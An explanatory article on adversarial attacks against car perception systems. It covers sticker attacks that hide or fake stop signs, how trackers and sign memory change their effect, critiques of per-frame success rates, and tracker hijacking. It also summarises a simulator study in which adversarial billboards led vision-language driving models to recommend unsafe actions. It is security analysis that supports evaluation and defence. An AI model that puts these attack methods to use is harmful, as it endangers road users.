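# Measuring adversarial attacks on perception systems that combine detections over time: per-frame success rates, system-level measures and road tests

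## How a camera system turns many frames into one decision

A camera-based perception system turns video into a list of the things in view. In a car, it reads traffic signs, detects pedestrians and other vehicles, and passes the results to a dashboard display or to the software that steers and brakes. These systems are now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found evidence that thirteen use windshield cameras to read signs.

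Someone can fool the neural networks inside these systems by deliberately altering a scene, which is called an *adversarial attack*. For instance, a printed sticker on a stop sign can cause a network to miss the sign, although any person would still recognise it. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on sign recognition since 2017, and they usually score them by the *per-frame success rate*, the share of video frames in which the attack fools the network. However, a car's software combines dozens of frames into one conclusion before the car acts. Depending on how the software combines them, an attack that fools the same share of frames can be harmless or fully successful.

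### One stop sign, from camera to brake

A car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour takes 20 or 30 pictures (frames) a second with its camera, so it moves roughly half a metre from one frame to the next. If the sign becomes readable at 30 metres, it will appear in some 45 to 67 frames before the car passes it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Seeing isn't Believing* that the size, shape and reflections of the sign in the picture all change as the car moves. A sticker that works at 25 metres may therefore do nothing at 10.

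An *object detector*, a neural network trained to find and label objects, processes each frame separately. For each candidate object, it outputs a box around the object's position, a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. The software then discards candidates that score below a *confidence threshold*. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) places this step near the start of the standard procedure. If the threshold is 0.5, an attack that lowers a stop sign's score from 0.9 to 0.6 fails in that frame, while one that lowers it to 0.49 hides the sign.

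Detectors also make mistakes when there is no attacker. A passing lorry can hide a sign for a few frames, or a red advertisement may look like a stop sign from one angle. A car that reacted to every such error would brake for signs that aren't there and lose track of real ones, so another stage collects detections over time. That stage can be a *tracker*, which links detections in successive frames into one continuing object, or a dedicated memory for signs.

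In a car with driver assistance, the result may only light up a stop-sign symbol on the dashboard. In a self-driving car, it goes on to further software. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on driving software, describes the main stages: prediction, which estimates where other road users will go, and planning, which chooses the car's own path and speed. A controller then works the brakes. Because braking takes distance, all the earlier stages must finish while the car still has room to stop. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) followed a stop sign through this whole chain in a simulator. They found that the car still stops if the tracker holds the sign before the car gets as close as its minimum braking distance.

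### Hiding, appearing and transfer attacks

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls these *evasion attacks*. The attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself, and the changed input is called an *adversarial example*. A *hiding attack* makes the system miss a real object or sign, and an *appearing attack* makes it detect one that is not there. Hiding a stop sign can cause a car to enter an intersection without stopping, while a false stop sign can make it brake hard where the driver behind does not expect it. Shen and colleagues also list blocked traffic as a harm, which happens when a car stays stopped in the road because it keeps detecting a nonexistent obstacle or red light.

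A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture. This is a useful worst case for research but seldom realistic for a production car, because the manufacturer keeps the software closed. An outsider can instead try a *transfer attack*, which is developed on a publicly available model and then used against the unknown one. Transfer attacks work as often as they do partly because different models tend to learn overlapping boundaries between object classes, as NIST reports from several studies.

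### Three ways of combining frames

The simplest system uses only the detector's output for the current frame. If the detector finds a sign in one frame and misses it in the next, the sign disappears from the result. The per-frame success rate therefore accurately measures how often an attack makes the result wrong. If an attack fools the detector in 40% of frames, the result is wrong 40% of the time.

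A tracker links detections across frames. It uses each known object's position and speed to predict where the object's box will be in the next frame. It then matches the predicted boxes with the new detections, mostly by how much they overlap, and updates every object that has a match. Two thresholds determine when the tracker adds or drops an object, and later work has kept the names given to them in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019). The *hit count*, H, is the number of consecutive detections a tracker needs before it accepts a new object. This filters out brief errors, such as an advertisement that looks like a stop sign for one frame. The *reserved age*, R, is the number of consecutive missed frames after which the tracker drops an object. Until then, the tracker keeps moving the object along its predicted path, so it can follow an object through a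 short gap in detections, such as when a lorry blocks the camera's view. Designers commonly set R to several times H.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a looser entry rule that requires M detections within the last N frames, so a single gap does not restart the count. The memory is short under either rule. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, part of an open-source driving system, has a default lifetime of one second for the trackers that follow cars, cyclists and pedestrians, according to its documentation.

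In the remaining arrangement, the system stores a detected sign's type and position until the car passes that position, however long that takes. Wang, Xie and colleagues found this behaviour in three of the four production cars they tested and call it *spatial memorization*. It suits signs because, unlike pedestrians, they stay in place. A driver who has spent a minute in a queue behind a van that hides a stop sign must still obey the sign.

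### Every moment against any moment

If a system has lasting memory, an attack that hides a sign must succeed at every moment when the system could establish the sign, because a single failure puts the sign into memory, and later successes cannot remove it. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed at only one such moment.

Wang, Xie and colleagues illustrate this with an approach divided into two stretches of road, where an attack never works in one stretch and always works in the other. If the camera takes equally many frames in each, the per-frame success rate is 50% for both hiding and appearing attacks. If the system also has a lasting memory, the hiding attack succeeds on 0% of drives, because the system detects the real sign in the stretch where the attack fails, stores it and displays it when the driver needs it. The appearing attack succeeds on 100% of drives, because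 the system also stores the false detection from the stretch where the attack works. The per-frame rate therefore overstates the danger of the hiding attack and understates the reliability of the appearing attack.

The order of the stretches matters with a tracker but not with lasting memory. The table below assumes that the attack never works in the far stretch and always works in the near one.

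| How the system combines frames | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The real sign drops out as soon as the near stretch begins | The false sign shows as soon as the near stretch begins |
| Tracker | The real sign drops out only if the near stretch lasts at least R frames | The false sign shows after H frames of the near stretch |
| Memory until the car passes the sign | Never succeeds | Always succeeds |

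At 30 miles per hour, a tracker with a lifetime of one second would keep the real sign for another 13 metres, which may or may not be enough for the car to reach its braking point. If the attack instead works in the far stretch and fails in the near one, the tracker picks up the real sign only H frames into the near stretch, which may be too late for the car to stop. A tracker therefore falls between the extremes, and the result for a given attack depends on where along the road it works.

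The "moment" in this argument is longer than a single frame. For a tracker it is a run of H detections, and for a sign memory it is some minimum viewing time that outsiders have to estimate. The pattern of fooled frames therefore matters as well as their share. Suppose H is three and the tracker requires an unbroken run. An appearing attack that fools the detector in every second frame has a success rate of 50%, yet the tracker never accepts the false object. A hiding attack with the same pattern stops the tracker from ever accepting the real sign, because the sign is never detected three times in a row. So a per-frame rate can also understate a hiding attack. Such a regular pattern is unlikely on a real road, though. The sign's apparent size and angle change gradually, and the success rates that Wang, Xie and colleagues measured differ widely from one five-metre stretch to another, so the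 two-stretch example is the better guide.

Early work on physical attacks applied the same standard to hiding real objects and making false ones appear. Zhao and colleagues held that a practical attack on a detector should work on "most, if not all" frames. Against a system with lasting memory, hiding an object requires success on more than just "most" frames, while making a false one appear requires far fewer. Wang, Xie and colleagues reflected this difference in two calculated scores, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing.

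### Detector output, perception result and vehicle behaviour

An attack can affect three levels of the system. *Detector output* is the list of objects detected in one frame. The *combined perception result* is the system's output after it merges many frames, often shown as a symbol on the dashboard. *Vehicle behaviour* is what the car then does, such as stopping at the line or driving over it.

An attack that succeeds at one level may fail at the next. The system's memory of earlier frames can make up for missed detections, so the combined result stays correct. Even a wrong combined result may not change how the car drives. Shen and colleagues give the example of an object that the detector misses at long range, before automatic emergency braking needs to act. A car that begins to slow for a sign also captures more frames per metre, so the system gets more chances to detect the sign than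 a recording made at constant speed would suggest. A *closed-loop* test includes this feedback between the car's driving and what its camera records.

The literature uses "system level" for two of these outcomes, so a reported system-level success can mean either that the car displayed the wrong symbol or that it ran a stop sign. Shen and colleagues reserve the term for vehicle behaviour, measured with the full driving software in a closed loop. Wang, Xie and colleagues apply it to the sign display when the driver has to react, which is before the car passes a stop sign or as it passes a speed limit sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also used the display in a road test, with an experimenter in the back seat watching the dashboard and central screen for the sign.

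Drivers need to know the combined result and how the car behaves, and a per-frame success rate is of no use to them. If the car only displays signs, the driver is also the last safeguard, because a wrong symbol does no harm to someone who reads the actual signs. European law relies on the driver in this way. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) covers intelligent speed assistance, which shows the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car when it goes too fast. It leaves the driver responsible for obeying the actual limit and requires manufacturers to say so in the user instructions.

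The regulation requires tests of the system's combined result. The system must determine a posted speed limit no later than two seconds after the car passes the sign, provided it had an unobstructed view of the sign for at least one second. On a real-world drive, where it may use map data as well as the camera, it must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance. The test signs must be free of significant damage and covering, so a pass is no evidence about signs altered to deceive the camera, which manufacturers would have to test separately.

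Developers of the detection model still need per-frame results, because the detector is the part they can retrain. A dashboard symbol that fails to light up doesn't show which frames went wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues note the same limitation in production cars, whose closed software prevents researchers from tracing a vulnerability to its cause or evaluating a defence. Developers need the results broken down by distance, and they need to know how the rest of the system combines them. If the system keeps detections in lasting memory, one stretch of reliable detection defeats a hiding attack, provided it comes early enough to act on. To resist an appearing attack, the detector must avoid sustained false detections along the entire approach.

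## The per-frame success rate and what it leaves out

### The dispute of 2017

The per-frame success rate developed during a 2017 dispute over whether altered signs could fool a moving car. Earlier experimenters had printed altered images and photographed each one once, up close. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. They printed clean and altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran the photographs through YOLO, a widely used object detector. The paper signs were much smaller than real ones, so these distances corresponded to a few metres on the road.

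At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by the most effective of three methods. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones. Lu and colleagues also calculated a *destruction rate*, the share of alterations that worked on the digital image but stopped working once printed and photographed. For the same method, this rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. They concluded that an altered sign would fool a car only from a small range of distances, and that the controller would "make the right decision most of the time".

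This argument already concerned whole systems, because it relied on correct frames outnumbering wrong ones. But Lu and colleagues did not test a controller, and even without an attack their detector missed 72% of the signs at 1.5 metres, so there were few correct detections for the attack to disrupt. Distance also did not weaken every pattern, since a coarser one, made to fool a sign classifier, worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5.

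Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers to work across many distances and angles. They filmed a stop sign from a car that started about 76 metres away and drove at up to 20 miles per hour. They kept every tenth frame and cropped it to the sign. One network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 84.8% of these frames, and a second network misclassified it in 87.5%.

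Researchers scored many frames because they expected a car to vote over a set of frames before acting. If a system takes a simple majority over the whole approach, the share of fooled frames decides the outcome, and the attack succeeds when that share is above 50%. Trackers and sign memories don't work by majority, but researchers kept using the measure.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the standard detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt's footage and reported that both found the altered signs about as well as real ones, though they gave no rates. They argued that this was because Eykholt and colleagues had attacked a *classifier*, which only labels an image already cropped to the sign. A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, and its boxes are seldom exact, so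 the pattern reaches the labelling step shifted and rescaled.

They thought a pattern might occasionally fool a detector, but called this "significantly less of a nuisance". That is reasonable for hiding attacks but wrong for appearing attacks on a car with spatial memorization, where a false sign may only have to fool the detector once.

Lu's group had left open the possibility of physical patterns that fool detectors, arguing only that there was no evidence for them yet. The evidence came within about two months. In December, the group itself built objects that fooled both detectors, although the objects needed large alterations (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). Eykholt's group extended its stickers to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), with one attack that hid stop signs and another that made detectors report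 stop signs that were not there. According to Zhao and colleagues, the hiding attack worked from up to 9 metres and the appearing attack from up to 3 metres. Their own attacks reached 25 metres. From a car at 30 km/h, their hiding attack succeeded in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% at a crossroad, and their appearing attack succeeded in 76% and 78%.

After that, there was little doubt that a printed pattern filmed from a moving car could fool a detector. But each of these results was the share of frames in a recorded video where the attack worked, so it was still unclear whether the car would then do the wrong thing.

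### How researchers calculate the rate

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote the measure out in full. (They are a different group from the Jia and colleagues who named the tracker thresholds in 2019.) Their formula is:

success rate = ΣN_s / ΣN_a × 100%

The sums run over the frames of a video. N_s is 1 for a frame in which the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. N_a is 1 for every frame counted in the denominator.

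| Attack | Numerator: N_s is 1 when | Denominator: N_a is 1 for |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | the detector scores the clean sign above 0.25 and the altered sign below 0.25 | every frame |
| Appearing | the detector labels the attacker's object as the chosen sign | every frame |

The score is the probability that an object is present multiplied by the probability of its most likely class. In a road test at 20 to 30 km/h, the hiding attack succeeded in 96.48% of 824 frames and the appearing attack in 60.48% of 630 frames.

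The condition on the clean sign is needed because detectors also miss signs that nobody has attacked. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised this objection to the early stop-sign attacks, arguing that no detector is 100% accurate, so designers of self-driving cars must already build controls that cope with missed signs. A fair score has to separate these ordinary misses from the ones the attack causes, and researchers have done this in different ways.

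Suppose a detector finds a clean sign from 80 of 100 camera positions. It finds the altered sign from only 20, all of them among the 80. The attack then gets three different scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every miss (the formula of Zhao and colleagues, which has no clean-sign condition) | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Count a miss only where the clean sign was found, and divide by all frames (Jia and colleagues) | 60 / 100 | 60% |
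| Leave out frames where the clean sign was missed (the rule of Eykholt and colleagues, applied to hiding) | 60 / 80 | 75% |

Under Jia and colleagues' rule, a hiding attack cannot score higher than the detector's success rate on the clean sign, here 80%, so a poor detector makes the attack look weaker. Counting every miss has the opposite effect because it attributes the detector's ordinary failures to the attack.

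### Averaging over distance bins

Most researchers also split the approach into distance bins. Jia and colleagues used one bin for the last 10 metres and 5-metre bins from there to 30 metres. They calculated a separate rate for each combination of distance, angle and lighting, using more than 200 frames for each.

Averaging success rates across distance bins corrects for the car's speed. At 30 frames a second, a car's camera records 18 frames over 5 metres at 30 km/h and 90 at 6 km/h, so pooling all frames gives more weight to the stretches driven slowly. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres, which gives a plain average of about 80%. If the car covered the far bin at 30 km/h and the near one at 6 km/h, the pooled rate would be 73% with the same sticker and detector.

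The distance bins also show where an attack works, which a single average over the approach does not. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack was strongest far away, while their appearing attack was strongest close up, with a success rate over 98% between 5 and 10 metres on a cloudy day. Jia and colleagues' appearing attack almost always failed beyond 25 metres in daylight.

The bin's 200 frames must come from slower or repeated passes, because a car at 30 km/h doesn't capture that many in 5 metres at ordinary frame rates. The bin's success rate estimates how often the detector fails at that distance, but it doesn't show the order of the failures on any one pass.

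### Two approaches with the same rate

In this example, a hiding attack targets a sign seen by a car whose tracker has a hit count (H) of three and a reserved age (R) of five. At the tenth frame, the car decides whether to brake. D marks a frame in which the detector finds the sign, and M marks a frame in which it misses the sign.

| Approach | Frames 1 to 10 | Per-frame success rate | Longest run of misses | Sign at frame 10 |
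|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered misses | D D D D D M M M M M | 50% | 5 | Lost |
| Scattered misses | D D D M M D M M D M | 50% | 2 | Held |

In both approaches, the tracker accepts the sign at frame 3. When the misses are clustered, it drops the sign at the fifth miss in a row, just as the car has to decide, and the attack succeeds. When the misses are scattered, each new detection resets the count, so the tracker keeps the sign and the attack fails.

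The length of the longest run isn't enough to predict the outcome either. If the frames of the clustered approach are reversed so that the five misses come first, the tracker accepts the sign at frame 8 and still holds it at frame 10. The attack then fails, although the per-frame success rate and the longest run are the same. The outcome also depends on when the car must decide. If it had needed to decide at frame 9 in the original order, the tracker would still have held the sign. If the car has spatial memorization and needs three frames to store a sign, the attack fails in all these versions.

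Zhao and colleagues made an early attempt to keep some of this information. They reported the success rate over a whole video and the best rate over any 100 consecutive frames (3.3 seconds). In outdoor tests against YOLO, all but one of their sticker styles scored above 50% over the whole video and 93% or more in the best window. The gap between the two rates shows how strongly the successes clustered in time.

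However, these stickers were meant to hide signs, and the success of a hiding attack against a system with lasting memory depends on its worst window. The best window would be informative if the attack were an appearing attack.

### Refinements since 2025

Recent work has improved how the measure defines a hidden object and accounts for how long a failure lasts and where the attack works from.

#### Stricter counting of hidden people

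Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that hide pedestrians in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. Researchers usually count a pedestrian as hidden if no predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 0.5, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A pedestrian can therefore count as hidden even when the detector finds their upper body. Cao and colleagues argue that a car would still brake in that case, so the usual measures exaggerate the danger.

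Under their *Practical Attack Success Rate*, a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches the person's true box. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. The score is the number of successful images divided by the number in which the detector found anyone before the attack. Their own attack scored up to 52% against detectors it was not developed on and up to 54% on unfamiliar datasets.

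The rule sets a strict standard for hiding a person, but it counts an image as a success if the attack hides anyone in it, so crowded scenes raise the score. If an attack hides each person 10% of the time, independently of the others, the average score is 10% for images with one person and 41% for images with five.

The score also treats each frame separately, which matters when researchers apply it to video. If an attack hides one pedestrian in the odd frames and another in the even frames, every frame counts as a success and the score is 100%. Yet any tracker that tolerates a single missed frame would keep tracking both pedestrians once it had accepted them. The new rule fixes a real fault in how researchers judge a single image, but it still produces a per-frame rate.

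#### Runs of consecutive successes

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, measured duration. They tested three vision-language driving models, which take camera images and describe in words what the car should do. In a simulator, they placed adversarial images on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard beside a concrete barrier. A frame counted as a success if the model recommended the attacker's unsafe action, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian. The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with the attack and 3.8% to 6.3% without it.

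Fernandez and colleagues also found the longest unbroken run of successes in each trial. The averages ranged from 6.2 to 7.8 frames. A trial had 8 to 12 frames, taken half a second apart, so these runs lasted roughly three to four seconds. If each of ten frames had an independent 75% chance of success, the longest run would average about five frames. The observed runs were longer because the failures clustered, which fits the finding that the attacks worked mainly at middle distances and failed very near and very far away.

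From these runs, Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring three to five agreeing frames would not stop the attack, but they report no test of such a filter. For one of the models, Dolphins, only 80% of trials had a run of five or more successes, so a five-frame filter should have blocked the attack in the other 20%. At the speeds in the two scenes, the car also moves about 4 metres between samples in town and nearly 12 on the motorway, so a run of successes in the samples could contain correct frames in between.

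The length of the longest run also doesn't show where the run occurred. Three seconds of wrong advice are much less dangerous if they end while the car can still brake than if they end at the crossing.

#### Success by viewing condition

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measure how an attack's success depends on the camera's position. They reconstruct a real place in three dimensions from photographs, attach an adversarial patch to an object in it, render the scene from thousands of viewpoints, and report the success rate for each bin of distance and angle. They tested 59 scenes centred on a single object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. A patch that worked from the view it was designed for often failed once the camera moved, and in the driving scenes the effect depended on the direction the camera moved.

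For attacks that hide objects, they also subtract the failures that occur without the patch:

attack gain = success rate with the patch − failure rate without it

In the invented example of 100 camera positions, the detector misses the altered sign in 80% and the clean one in 20%, so the attack gain is 60 percentage points. The gain is suitable for judging the patch but not the car, because a tracker responds to a miss in the same way whatever caused it. If a detector misses a distant sign 70% of the time without the patch and 75% with it, the gain is only 5 points, but the car still can't reliably detect the sign.

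Yuan and Zhang compared their rendered patches with printed ones in seven scenes, with about 305 photographs per scene. The printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs, and the rendered ones in 45.96% of the matching views. The simpler and more common method of pasting a flat patch onto the image gave a success rate of 51.72%. Its error was largest at close range and steep angles, where it predicted 59.85% but the printed patches succeeded in 0.19%.

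The near-perfect agreement overall is partly an effect of averaging. In the bins beyond 3 metres, the renderings were far too favourable to the attacker:

| Distance and angle | Printed patch | Rendered patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, 0–15° | 62.57% | 58.55% |
| 1–3 m, 0–15° | 60.71% | 63.74% |
| Over 3 m, 0–15° | 24.70% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m, 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% |
| All views | 45.26% | 45.96% |

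Yuan and Zhang suggest that small reconstruction errors matter more at long range because the object covers fewer pixels, and they base their conclusions mainly on near and medium distances. This is a serious limit for traffic signs, since a car has to react to a sign from well beyond 3 metres. The check also used an image classifier rather than a detector. The method treats each view separately, and Yuan and Zhang say they did not study changes over time or complete driving systems.

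### Why per-frame rates are still useful

Researchers still use per-frame rates despite these criticisms, mostly because the data are easy to collect. Jia and colleagues collected more than 100,000 frames with two phones. A drive past a sign in a production car produces only one result, which is whether the attack succeeded. A team would need about 100 drives for every combination of sign, car and lighting to estimate a success rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

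Researchers can also run recorded frames through a different detector later. Lu and colleagues could challenge Eykholt's stickers in 2017 because they had the original videos. Zhao and colleagues ran their own recordings through several detectors that they had not designed the attacks for. One of these, Mask R-CNN, missed the hidden stop sign in only 9% of outdoor frames but detected the false one in 56.2%. They suggest that this model is very sensitive to stop signs, which would matter to a developer choosing between detectors.

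Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 824 frames from a road test provide much less evidence than 824 independent trials. Fernandez and colleagues accounted for this by treating frames from the same trial as related in their statistics. Detection thresholds also differ between papers. A sign that scores 0.3 counts as detected under Jia and colleagues' threshold of 0.25, but as hidden under the threshold of 0.5 that Zhao and colleagues used to compare detectors. Two published rates are comparable only if the thresholds, the treatment of clean-sign failures and the range of distances all match.

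Much of the information lost in a per-frame success rate is easy to keep. Anyone who calculates the rate from a continuous recording already has the result for each frame in order. If they published that list with the distance to the sign in each frame, along with the same list for a clean sign, others could work out what a particular tracker or sign memory would have done.

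## Object trackers that forget only after many missed frames

Jia and colleagues, who named the two tracker thresholds in 2019, were also the first to test attacks on a detector and tracker together. They found that hiding a tracked object works reliably only if the detector misses it continuously for about two seconds. But shifting the detector's box for two or three frames can pull the tracker off the object.

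### Prediction, matching and the two thresholds

Their tracker followed the usual cycle of predicting each object's box, matching it with a new detection and updating the object. It assumed that each object moved at a steady speed, and it rejected matches whose boxes overlapped too little. It updated each object with a *Kalman filter*, which combines the prediction and its matching detection into a new estimate.

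If the tracker predicts a car at pixel 500 and the detector finds it at pixel 510, a filter that weights both equally estimates the car's position as pixel 505. It also raises its estimate of the car's speed, because the car is further along than predicted.

Jia and colleagues set H, the number of consecutive detections needed to accept an object, to a fifth of the frame rate, and R, the number of consecutive misses needed to drop it, to twice the frame rate. At 30 frames a second, H is 6 frames (0.2 seconds) and R is 60 frames (2 seconds). They took these values from *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* (2019), which tuned them to maximise a benchmark score on videos of pedestrians. The tracker in that paper could recognise a lost person by appearance, which makes it more useful to remember lost objects for a long time.

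Other trackers drop objects much sooner. Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) set R to 1 in SORT, a widely used tracker they introduced in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*. They argued that long predictions are unreliable because a steady speed is a poor guide to an object's movement. SORT's default H is 3, according to *Tracking Pedestrian Heads in Dense Crowd* (2021). The tracker in *aUToTrack* (2019), built for a self-driving car competition, drops an established object after 5 missed frames. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that real driving systems tend to use smaller values than theirs, and repeated their tests with R = 5 and H = 2.

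### Erasing a tracked car

Jia and colleagues drew 100 random clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of driving videos, and picked 20 of them by hand. Ten showed a parked vehicle and ten showed a vehicle moving ahead of the camera. They altered a small area on the back of each vehicle in the recorded frames and ran the altered frames through the detector YOLOv3 and the tracker. They counted an attack as successful if, after the attack stopped, the tracker could no longer match the vehicle to any object it was following.

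They first reproduced an earlier attack that makes the detector miss the vehicle. It worked reliably only when it fooled the detector for at least R frames in a row. Shorter runs succeeded in at most about 25% of cases. In those cases, a change of heading during the missed frames made the vehicle reappear away from its predicted position.

Jia and colleagues concluded that such an attack needs a per-frame success rate above 98%. The exact figure is 59/60, or 98.3%, because a single failure in 60 frames interrupts the run. They added that no published attack had come close, and the best road result they cited was 72%, which Zhao and colleagues had reached at 30 km/h. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) also noted in *F&F Attack* that attacks on the detector alone usually have to fool it in many successive frames.

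### Is 98% the right threshold?

The requirement of 60 consecutive misses follows from the tracker's design. The 98% figure is less certain, and the paper presents it both as the rate an attack needs and as a rate that is still too low.

A per-frame success rate of 98% is neither necessary nor sufficient to make the tracker drop a car it is already tracking. Over 120 frames (four seconds), if the detector misses the car in the first 60 frames and finds it in the other 60, the success rate is only 50%, but the tracker drops the car. If the detector finds the car only in frames 41 and 81, the rate is 98.3%, but the tracker keeps the car because the longest run of misses is 40 frames.

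It could still be a reasonable guide if misses fell at random. Suppose the detector misses the object in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. The chance of at least R consecutive misses in N frames is then:

P = p^R × [1 + (N − R)(1 − p)], for R ≤ N ≤ 2R

In *A note on the closed-form solution for the longest head run problem*, Malinovsky (2020) derived this formula for a problem that Abraham de Moivre posed in 1738. When N is no more than 2R, there is room for only one run of R or more misses. The run starts at the first frame with probability p^R. If it starts at one of the next N − R frames, a detection must come just before it, so each of these starts has probability (1 − p)p^R. Adding these probabilities gives the formula.

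With R = 60, the chances are:

| Chance of a miss in each frame | Tracker drops the object within 60 frames | Within 120 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 95% | 5% | 18% |
| 98% | 30% | 65% |
| 98.3% (59/60) | 36% | 73% |
| 99% | 55% | 88% |

The claim is roughly right for a tracker with a two-second memory. The attack is unlikely to succeed at a miss rate of 90% and likely to succeed at 99%, and over four seconds its chance of success passes one half at about 97.3%. But there is no sharp threshold at 98%, and the chance depends on how long the object stays in view. If a stop sign becomes readable at 30 metres, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour captures about 67 frames of it. At a miss rate of 98%, the chance of 60 consecutive misses within those frames is only 34%.

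Attacks have also improved since 2019. The hiding attack in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* succeeded in 96.48% of frames in a 2022 road test. If misses had been independent from frame to frame, the chance of 60 consecutive misses within 120 frames would have been 36%.

#### Trackers with shorter memories

The answer changes completely when R is small. Malinovsky also gives a rule for longer stretches of video, which builds up the probability one frame at a time. If y(n) is the chance that a long enough run has occurred by frame n, then:

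y(n + 1) = y(n) + [1 − y(n − R)] × (1 − p) × p^R

The second term is the chance that the first such run ends at frame n + 1. This happens when frames with no such run are followed by a detection and then R misses.

The table below applies this rule to 120 frames. The middle column uses a value from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which works through a safety case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash.

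| Chance of a miss in each frame | R = 5 | R = 9 | R = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 0.2% | Practically 0 |
| 50% | 87% | 11% | Practically 0 |
| 70% | Over 99.9% | 79% | Practically 0 |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 1% |

At Zhao and colleagues' per-frame success rate of 72%, a tracker with R = 60 would drop the object in about one in 20 million four-second stretches, while one with R = 5 would almost always drop it. The 98% figure therefore applies only to one setting of one tracker. Even without an attack, a tracker with R = 5 would drop a distant car in about one stretch in five if the detector missed the car in 30% of frames.

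#### Why real frames break the formula

All these probabilities assume that a detector's misses are independent from frame to frame, which is not realistic for video. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, point out that a detector tends to repeat its errors because successive views of an object are similar. In their example from a driving dataset, a laser-based detector lost a tracked car for three steps in a row, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. A tracker that modeled misses as independent, with a 5% miss rate, would have lowered the probability that the car existed from 99.9% to 11%. When Motro and Ghosh allowed for persistent misses, the probability fell only to 87.5%.

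A long run of misses is much more likely when misses cluster. If frames are independent and the miss rate is 90%, runs of misses last 10 frames on average, and the chance of a 60-frame run within 120 frames is 1%. If the miss rate stays at 90% but runs average 100 frames, the chance rises to 80%. Even at a miss rate of 50%, runs averaging 100 frames would give a 44% chance.

So the formula can badly underestimate a hiding attack against a tracker that forgets objects only after many missed frames. The successes in Zhao and colleagues' recordings did cluster in this way.

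### Objects the tracker has not yet accepted

The tracker was already following the vehicles in this experiment when the attack began, whereas a sticker on a stop sign is there from the moment the sign comes into view. The sticker therefore only has to prevent 6 consecutive detections, which is much easier than causing 60 consecutive misses. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the tracker would never accept the sign in 94% of 120-frame approaches at a miss rate of 70%, and in 38% at a miss rate of 50%.

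Jia and colleagues used a stop sign as an example of an object that takes 60 fooled frames to erase. That holds only if the detector has already found the sign in six consecutive frames, or 0.2 seconds. This may well happen on a real road, since many stickers fail over part of the approach, and detections cluster, which makes six in a row more likely than if frames were independent.

For appearing attacks, the low value of H helps the attacker. The thresholds that Jia and colleagues used do not support their statement that it is highly difficult to create a track for a fake object directly. If each frame has an independent 70% chance of containing a false box, the chance of 6 in a row within 120 frames is 99.6%. At 50%, it is 62%. These figures are upper limits, because the boxes must also overlap enough from frame to frame for the tracker to link them. The tracker keeps a false object it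 has accepted for two seconds after the last false detection.

At the same 70% per-frame success rate, an attack is thus almost certain to make the tracker accept a steady false object but has practically no chance of erasing a real object that it already tracks.

### Moving the box instead of erasing it

Jia and colleagues then tested an attack they called *tracker hijacking*, which makes the detector report the vehicle slightly to one side of its true position. The false box still overlaps the box the tracker predicted, so the tracker matches it to the same vehicle and updates the vehicle's position and speed. The tracker then predicts that the vehicle will keep moving sideways. When correct detections return, they may be too far from the predicted box to match it.

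On average, the attack had to fool only two or three consecutive frames. It succeeded in nearly 100% of cases when it fooled three frames, and in 50% or 30% when it fooled one, depending on how much weight the filter gave to new detections. It needed fewer frames to make a parked car seem to move into the road than to make a car ahead seem to move out of the way.

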